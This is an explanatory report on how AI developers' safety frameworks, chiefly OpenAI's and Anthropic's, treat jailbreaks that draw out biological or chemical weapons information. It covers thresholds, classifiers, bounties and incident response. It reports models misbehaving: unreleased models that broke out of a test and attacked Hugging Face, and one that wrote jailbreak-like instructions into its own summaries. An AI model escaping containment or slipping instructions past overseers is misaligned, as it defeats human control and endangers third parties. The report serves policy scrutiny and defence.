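# How AI developers' safety frameworks treat jailbreaks that yield weapons information

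## What a safety framework is and where a jailbreak enters it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle the most severe risks from its models, including which abilities it would treat as dangerous, what protection each calls for, and who decides whether to release a model. Developers use names such as Preparedness Framework or Responsible Scaling Policy for these documents, which apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons among the risks. The exception is Cohere, whose framework covers risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

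Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and they add further safeguards around the models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it helps anyway. This report examines what developers have promised to do when someone finds a jailbreak, and whether they keep those promises.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The practice spread after 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among them. Four more joined later.

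Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. A company would develop or deploy a model only if its protective measures kept the remaining risk below those thresholds. The signatories also promised to keep checking whether these measures were still adequate, and this is the clause that applies when a jailbreak is found.

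METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that have not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, still found no framework at Z.ai (Zhipu's present name), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Companies that have a framework revise it often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from February 2026 or later. Anyone checking whether a company kept its commitments therefore needs the version in force at the time, especially now that law in California and the European Union refers to these documents.

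### From a named harm to a release

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The developer starts with a harm, such as a mass-casualty attack by someone with no training in biology, and works out how a model could contribute to it. The developer then uses those paths to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which stronger protection becomes mandatory. Amazon sets its threshold at a model whose interactive, expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

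Amazon adds that the instruction must give "material uplift". Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources and tools, so it depends on which ones the developer chooses for comparison. Amazon uses published research and tools such as internet search. If a developer instead compared its model with its rivals' models, the measured uplift would shrink each time a rival released a better one, even though the developer's own model was no safer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

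The developer then tests the model to find the most it can do. Testers have to get past the model's refusals, because a refusal does not show what information the model could provide. Seven of the twelve companies commit to testing in a way that does not underestimate the model's full ability.

If tests show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer must apply a matching set of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, calls such pairings "if-then commitments". The safeguards that matter for jailbreaks are those that keep users from getting dangerous help: refusal training, monitoring, account bans, limits on access, and classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and blocks what it judges dangerous. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sets the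 required strength of safeguards according to the attacker they should withstand. At its second level, even a determined user should not be able to extract CBRN weapons advice reliably, and at its fourth, the safeguards should withstand a concerted effort backed by a state programme. These safeguards work only while the developer keeps the model's parameters private, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifiers.

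Developers next assess residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, which is authorised attempts to find weaknesses by making a model or its safeguards fail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for an imaginary developer, sets an unusually concrete standard by requiring that thousands of hours of red-teaming fail to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. Microsoft's real framework is looser and commits the company to safeguards that keep the risk at "medium" on its own qualitative scale.

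Such vagueness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%. No developer reached 25% on stating how much risk it is prepared to accept, because the frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Even so, if a developer has never said how much risk is acceptable, an outsider cannot tell how bad a jailbreak has to be before the release is no longer justified.

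If the developer judges the residual risk acceptable, it releases the model and watches for misuse and new weaknesses. Amazon's framework provides for escalation and rapid fixes when someone reports a jailbreak. Commitments to halt deployment or development fit jailbreaks less well. METR counts nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but it defines both by a case in which dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards are ready. A jailbreak defeats safeguards that seemed ready, after the model is already in use. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

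### What a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak gets a user past a model's safeguards without changing the model's parameters or what it could in principle explain. The developer's argument for release was that the model has certain capabilities, that the safeguards stop nearly everyone from reaching them, and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. A jailbreak removes the second step, which leaves the conclusion unsupported even though the capability tests are still accurate. Stelling and colleagues make the general point that safeguards may need updating even while capabilities stay constant, because new lines of attack appear.

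A jailbreak is direct evidence only of a model's willingness, which is distinct from its ability and from harm in the world. Ability is what the model can do when nothing restricts it. Willingness, which here implies no state of mind, is what the model will give to a particular user through a particular product. Harm also requires a person who intends it, materials, equipment, practical skill and time. A jailbroken answer may be wrong or contain nothing that a library lacks, and in either case it does not show a dangerous ability. Even a correct answer leaves the laboratory work to do. In October 2025, the first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the evidence on AI help with biological weapons as limited and contested. It added that the help varies between stages of weapons development, and that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full complexity of that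 development.

The frameworks do not always distinguish between a model's ability to answer and its willingness to do so. Microsoft's lowest CBRN level includes a model that "does not respond" to queries about such attacks, as well as one that only repeats public information. Read literally, this definition could put a model with dangerous knowledge and good refusals at the bottom of the scale. A jailbreak would then raise its capability grade, which would not happen if the grade measured only capability. Microsoft is among the seven companies that commit to full-strength testing, which should catch the problem.

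Jailbreaks also differ in reach. Many work for only one or a few requests. In a universal jailbreak, by the definition the think tank CNAS uses, the same added text draws out prohibited answers across many requests, sometimes in unrelated fields. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the chance of a completed biological attack by multiplying together the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Someone who needs help at ten stages could use one universal jailbreak for all of them, but with only narrow jailbreaks would have to find a new one at each. If, for illustration, the chance of success at each stage were 50%, the chance of getting through all ten would be about one in a thousand. Each failed attempt also gives the developer another opportunity to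 catch the account through monitoring.

That calculation slightly overstates the defender's advantage. The ten chances are not independent, because a person who can find one narrow jailbreak can probably find another. A trained biologist who is stuck at a single stage may also need only one jailbreak.

No developer can expect to prevent every jailbreak. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, so the line it draws between them is always approximate. A developer can make the model stricter, but the model will then refuse more legitimate questions. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model would otherwise have withheld.

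### A calculation with invented numbers

The general formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is

$$Risk = N \times P_{success} \times H$$

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm if it does. The paper gives no values for N or H in biology. For a model behind safeguards, the chance of success splits into two parts: the chance that the person gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the help then suffices, meaning that it turns an attempt that would have failed into one that succeeds. Multiplying these by the number of serious attempts gives the expected number of extra attacks per year. Every figure in the table is made up, and only the proportions matter.

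| Invented case | Serious attempts a year | Chance of bypass | Chance that the help suffices | Expected extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 200 | 10% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Newer model, better safeguards | 200 | 5% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Newer model, universal jailbreak in circulation | 200 | 80% | 4% | 6.4 |

The newer model is twice as hard to jailbreak as the older one, but the risk has still doubled because the help it gives once jailbroken is four times as likely to be sufficient. To return the risk to its original level, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a bypass to 2.5%. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its safeguards have never been stronger while the danger from its product was growing. METR gives a different reason for scaling protective measures with a model's capabilities. It says more powerful systems will attract more sophisticated attempts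 to get around their restrictions.

The second and third rows describe the same model and differ in only one column, but the risk is sixteen times higher in the third. The same jailbreak on the older model would have produced 1.6 expected attacks, a quarter as many, so the seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on the model it is used on.

The table is crude in at least two ways. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, though a jailbreak that circulates publicly might lead more people to try. It also puts every physical obstacle into the column for whether the help suffices. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that AI currently does less to lower physical barriers than informational ones, but that biological design tools, automated laboratories and automated DNA synthesis may turn some physical barriers into informational ones. That would raise the figure in that column even if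 the developer changed neither the model nor its safeguards.

### Holding a jailbreak against a framework

Anyone comparing a reported jailbreak with the developer's promises needs to establish whether a capability threshold was involved, what response the developer had promised, and what happened.

The first question is whether the model had reached a capability threshold, because that affects which safeguards the framework required. If the model was below every threshold, the framework may not have required special safeguards, and the failure of the ordinary ones may not break any commitment, however alarming the output looks. Whether a model has reached a threshold is often uncertain. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all determined that their model may have reached the biological threshold, and put the corresponding safeguards in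 place as a precaution. Once a developer has done that, it is fair to hold it to those safeguards, whether or not anyone ever confirms the capability.

Developers promise responses that range from fixing the vulnerability to withdrawing the model. Some of these promises are worded so loosely that a developer could not break them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as a pause, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

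The facts of a jailbreak incident include when someone reported it, when the developer acted, and whether the fix kept working. They also include whether the output gave real uplift to a person who could have used it. This is usually the hardest part to establish, because the people best able to judge a dangerous answer have good reason not to publish it.

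## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI works under two safety frameworks. It first published the *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and last revised it on 15 April 2025, as version 2. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI calls the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and says the newer one applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. Anyone checking OpenAI's conduct after a jailbreak needs both, because the Preparedness Framework contains the detailed requirements for safeguards and the Frontier Governance Framework describes the response to an incident.

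The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition. Despite this lower threshold for harm, OpenAI kept its capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons almost unchanged.

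### The biological and chemical thresholds

The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, while a model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the definition of High and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical.

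| Level | What the model can do | What the Preparedness Framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (no named level in the older document) | Gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor uplift to experts | No special safeguards |
| High, Tier 2 | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
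| Critical, Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to tools and equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a model can reach High without being able to help a complete layperson. OpenAI's benchmark for a novel threat is a new agent as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top class. OpenAI measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT and stays fixed, whereas a baseline of rivals' models would change over time.

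Tier 1, the lowest tier, covers more than its description suggests. OpenAI's examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures, so a jailbroken answer can look like a laboratory protocol and still be Tier 1. Tier 2 help must resemble direct contact with a subject expert, be hard for a non-specialist to find in manuals or on the open internet, and be accurate enough for successful troubleshooting. A journalist or ordinary tester who obtains an alarming transcript will rarely be able to tell which tier it belongs in.

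OpenAI scrutinizes chemical weapons less than biological ones. It prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater, and it uses their results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. It could therefore underrate a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology. The part of the Critical definition about full automation also mentions only biological threats.

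### Why nuclear and radiological weapons have no threshold

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, to its Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. A tracked risk must be measurable, among other criteria. OpenAI argues that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise. If a model showed a meaningful ability to help, the company would "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government.

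That reasoning works better for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need no fissile material or bomb design. OpenAI calls the two risks related but distinct, and prioritizes research on nuclear risk because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm. The Frontier Governance Framework lists all four CBRN weapon types as one risk category, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats.

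OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear and radiological weapons, and tests whether they do. A jailbreak that produced such information would bypass those refusals without crossing any capability threshold. The document would give outsiders little basis for judging how serious the failure was.

### Who decides that the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and tools available. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or evaluations by outside experts. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

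For a model at High, staff then write a Safeguards Report that lists how the deployment could lead to severe harm and what protects against each possibility. Against malicious users, OpenAI can rely on any of three claims. The first is robustness, meaning that the model refuses to help them and withstands jailbreaks. The second is usage monitoring, which allows the company to stop or catch a user before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale". The third is trust-based access, meaning that only people who will not misuse the model can use it. At least one of these claims must hold for each plausible known route to severe harm.

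A deployment can therefore still meet the requirement after a jailbreak, provided that OpenAI's monitors detect the jailbreak and the company bans the account in time. This reasoning makes sense for an attacker who needs help over many weeks. It is weaker when a few answers are enough, because a ban does not take back information the user already has.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. Its recommendation is not binding, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group taking part. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board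 can reverse a decision. No one outside the company has a vote. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and may report suspected violations.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI developers' safety policies, objects that OpenAI does not say how much assurance its safeguards must provide. OpenAI lists ways to measure resistance to jailbreaks, including how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how often jailbreaks turn up in use, the results of public bounties and how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak, but it sets no numerical threshold for any of them. METR's sample framework, by contrast, requires thousands of hours of red-teaming without finding a universal jailbreak.

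OpenAI says it leaves the numbers out because safeguards should fit the particular threat and deployment, and because many of the techniques still need research. It commits to choosing an efficacy threshold for each safeguard as it prepares a release. The company used to rerun its capability evaluations on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed, with good reason, because refusals alone would produce a reassuring score even if they were easy to bypass.

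These are good arguments against a single permanent number for all models, but they don't rule out publishing the threshold for each release before OpenAI runs the tests. For models above High, OpenAI promises only to publish information about the safeguards, which it may redact or summarise. An outsider who learns that testers found a universal jailbreak in, say, forty hours cannot tell whether that result met the threshold OpenAI had set.

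### The clause on rivals

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival, sharing information to support that claim.

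The argument for such a clause is that safeguards block legitimate biologists along with attackers, and prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But if the rival has no safeguards, which is when the clause matters most, almost any safeguard would meet the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. Loosening safeguards could still add risk if OpenAI's model is easier to use than the rival's, or reaches people who would never have found the rival's. Because OpenAI must announce a change, critics could at least raise these points.

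Other companies' models also affect OpenAI's release decisions when it does not use the clause. The Safety Advisory Group weighs four considerations when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, and one of them is the baseline risk from other companies' models and the known safeguards on those models. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave this consideration.

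OpenAI has since argued for standards that would also bind its competitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. They argued that common standards would keep the more careful companies from losing ground. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests criteria based on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which is a different problem from whether users can jailbreak it.

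### From detection to external reporting

The Preparedness Framework has one general provision for safeguards that fail after release. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether they are still sufficient. The Frontier Governance Framework goes further by summarising OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

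Under that plan, OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, determine its severity and notify the relevant teams. A response team investigates the incident's root cause, scope and impact, and acts to contain it if necessary. After the investigation, the company works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective. It also checks whether the law or a voluntary commitment calls for an external report and, if so, sends the information to the authorities "within the required deadlines".

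Those deadlines come from the law. Neither framework sets a time limit for confirming a jailbreak, fixing it or telling the public. The Preparedness Framework mentions time to patch as an example of something the company could measure. The response plan includes a procedure for determining severity, but the published summary gives no levels, so a reader cannot tell whether a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would rank above a leak of a few users' data.

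Neither document states a condition for withdrawing a model after a jailbreak. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but this rule applies to the decision to release. The closest either document comes to a withdrawal condition is requiring OpenAI to record why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A universal jailbreak would be an obvious condition to include. OpenAI does not promise to publish these conditions or to withdraw the model if one occurs.

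OpenAI records its risk assessment for a model in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, the company will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". A serious jailbreak could meet that test. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but in that review it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A jailbreak does not change a model's capabilities, so the six-month review could overlook a serious one unless someone had already invoked the first rule.

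*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI already has systems for taking down released models when required. It also describes Control Room, introduced in November 2026, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. For cyber misuse, OpenAI has said that it may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, according to SC Media. Its reviewers then consider severity and repeat behaviour. Control Room and the cyber measures apply to individual requests, accounts or jobs, and do not establish how severe a jailbreak must be before OpenAI withdraws a model from all users.

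On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure with deadlines for disclosing misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the deadline is six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer. One of the first six reports described a model that had written jailbreak-like instructions into 27 of its own summaries. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. The procedure covers misbehaviour by models and sets no comparable deadline for cases in which a user jailbreaks a model on purpose.

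### How OpenAI has used High and Critical

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe biological risks. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

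The company did this as a precaution. The Frontier Governance Framework explains that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It adds that some of the company's tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score does not prove the ability exists. A High designation is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, but it still makes the High safeguards mandatory.

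Once a model has reached High capability, later models can reuse many of its safeguards, so OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones and little additional stress-testing. But resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on each model's own training. A classifier that worked well with GPT-5 could face different requests and answers with a later model, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

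In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same precaution to cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model had reached Critical, the first of its models to receive that designation. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

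Astra is an example of how OpenAI handles a Critical model, and the same rule applies at the biological threshold. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It writes that specification itself and can do so on the day it designates the model Critical, in which case there is no actual halt. *Path to Astra* announced the designation and the safeguards together. The earlier pause was a real constraint, but it covered only activities that fell below the new security standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite two weeks before Astra's designation but did not publish the new text before then.

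### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to the findings about Astra and to a July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on those models because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what they could do. The monitoring now checks every token, the small units of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

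Most of the changes concern what models do inside the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists isolated test environments, restrictions on network access and training against deception. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These measures could also help against jailbreaks, since a system that examines every token for dangerous activity could in principle catch a user as well as a misbehaving model. But a framework written in response to the Hugging Face incident could easily become much more exact about escaped models while leaving the rules on misuse as vague as they are now. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the next version will show whether the emergency measures have become permanent requirements.

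OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by the end of November 2026. Version 2 commits it to review the framework at least once a year and only "potentially" to update it, so the delay breaks no commitment. Meanwhile, the company has described its practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says that a framework for this is still in preparation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated computing environments (sandboxes). When staff use a model internally, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and after release it protects against both misuse and misalignment. The post also covers incident response and disclosure.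 A blog post can inform the public sooner than a revised framework, but OpenAI can replace a post without the Safety Advisory Group review required for changes to the Preparedness Framework.

Accounts also conflict on who is left to apply the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. In November, California sued the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safeguards and oversight on its experimental models. The complaint accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models, but objects that it removes or omits them during training and experiments.

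OpenAI has since given four outside organisations deeper access to its models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their first assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these assignments tests whether a user can jailbreak a released model into helping with a weapon.

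## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until 2026 the policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. Every Claude model before May 2025 ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic then activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its central promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

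### ASL-3 and the release of Claude Opus 4

A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic called this threshold CBRN-3.

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need the safeguards but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better, including on tests about acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers said it was qualitatively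 different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. It also wanted to have the safeguards working, and to start finding their flaws, before a model certainly required them. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model did not need ASL-3.

ASL-3 required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's CBRN abilities. Anthropic had to meet seven criteria, two of which matter most for jailbreaks. It had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. It also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully helping an attacker. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not specify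 a number of red-teaming hours. It argued that a sensible pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor misuse and respond.

The words "robust" and "persistent" are open to interpretation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets them as requiring the company to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build a CBRN weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way. Anthropic acknowledged stricter readings that would require it to block every path or stop every attempt, but rejected them as disproportionate. It pointed out that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Ending that easy access would close off the clearest route to catastrophe. This interpretation is reasonable, but Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to read it and judged that it had met it.

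### How Anthropic planned to find and fix jailbreaks

The main new safeguard was what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, clearly acceptable, and in between. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them to recognise harmful exchanges. These classifiers check both the user's messages and Claude's answers, and can block an answer while Claude is still producing it.

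Anthropic also has other ways to find jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. Slower monitoring programs examine conversations afterwards, when they can use more computing power but can no longer stop the answer. Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. It calculated that the top payment would come to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours.

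When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of the attack and train a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying the classifier can take days. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days, and to need weeks or months for any that exposed a fundamental weakness. If Anthropic's case for the safeguards materially weakened, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

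These time limits are more specific than anything in OpenAI's two frameworks. Anthropic was vaguer about what it would do if fixes failed. It said it might strengthen its classifiers or offer larger bounties, among other options, but it did not commit to any of them and did not list withdrawing the model. That omission became relevant in practice when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026.

### What ASL-3 left out

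Many published jailbreaks fall outside what ASL-3 was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* excludes jailbreaks that are not universal, misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, and single facts that are already easy to find, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It does so because the experts Anthropic consulted described weapons work as slow, skilled and prone to failure, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. A screenshot of Claude answering one forbidden question is therefore not evidence that ASL-3 failed.

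The CBRN-3 threshold covered chemical weapons, but a footnote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says that the classifiers initially focused "exclusively on biological weapons". Anthropic was still considering whether to extend the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. The main text of the shorter announcement describes them as blocking harmful CBRN information, so someone who read only that would probably assume they covered chemical weapons.

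If someone had published a jailbreak that drew chemical-weapons instructions from Claude Opus 4 in the weeks after its launch, it would have counted against Anthropic's claim to have met the ASL-3 standard, because the standard applied to all CBRN weapons. The jailbreak would have bypassed the model's refusal training, which Claude already had under ASL-2. The new classifiers did not target chemical weapons, so it would not have shown that anyone could defeat them or that the same method would work for biology. Anthropic could answer that it had concentrated on the likeliest paths to harm, but it kept its detailed threat models confidential, so nobody outside the company could check whether chemical weapons were among those paths.

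Anthropic's own chemical-weapons tests also do not show that the released model was safe. In a public challenge, the company asked red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic never deployed the classifiers used in that challenge, though their method was similar to that of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. The results therefore provide some evidence about the method, but very little about how the released model handled chemical weapons.

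The classifiers' scope may have changed since, so whether they covered a particular jailbreak may depend on its date. In the current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the original ones for both chemical and biological weapons, but does not specify which weapons they screen for.

### Does ASL-3 stop a determined attacker?

The four people who answered all eight questions in the public challenge needed about 50 hours each on average. Someone prepared to spend months building a weapon is unlikely to give up over that. The people most likely to finish a weapon are also likely to be unusually persistent, so a barrier that discourages casual users may not stop them. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) describe one such person, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build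 an explosive. They use his case to argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work, as a barrier.

In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic expects that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so finding a jailbreak once would not be enough. The jailbreak would have to work on many different questions without making the answers much worse, and keep working while paid testers searched for the same weakness. An attacker who found one would need to do so well before everyone else. Buying one on the black market would work only if nobody who had it reported it, and the purchase itself could be detected. A real attacker would also lack the feedback that testers in the challenge received from a grading system on how good their answers were.

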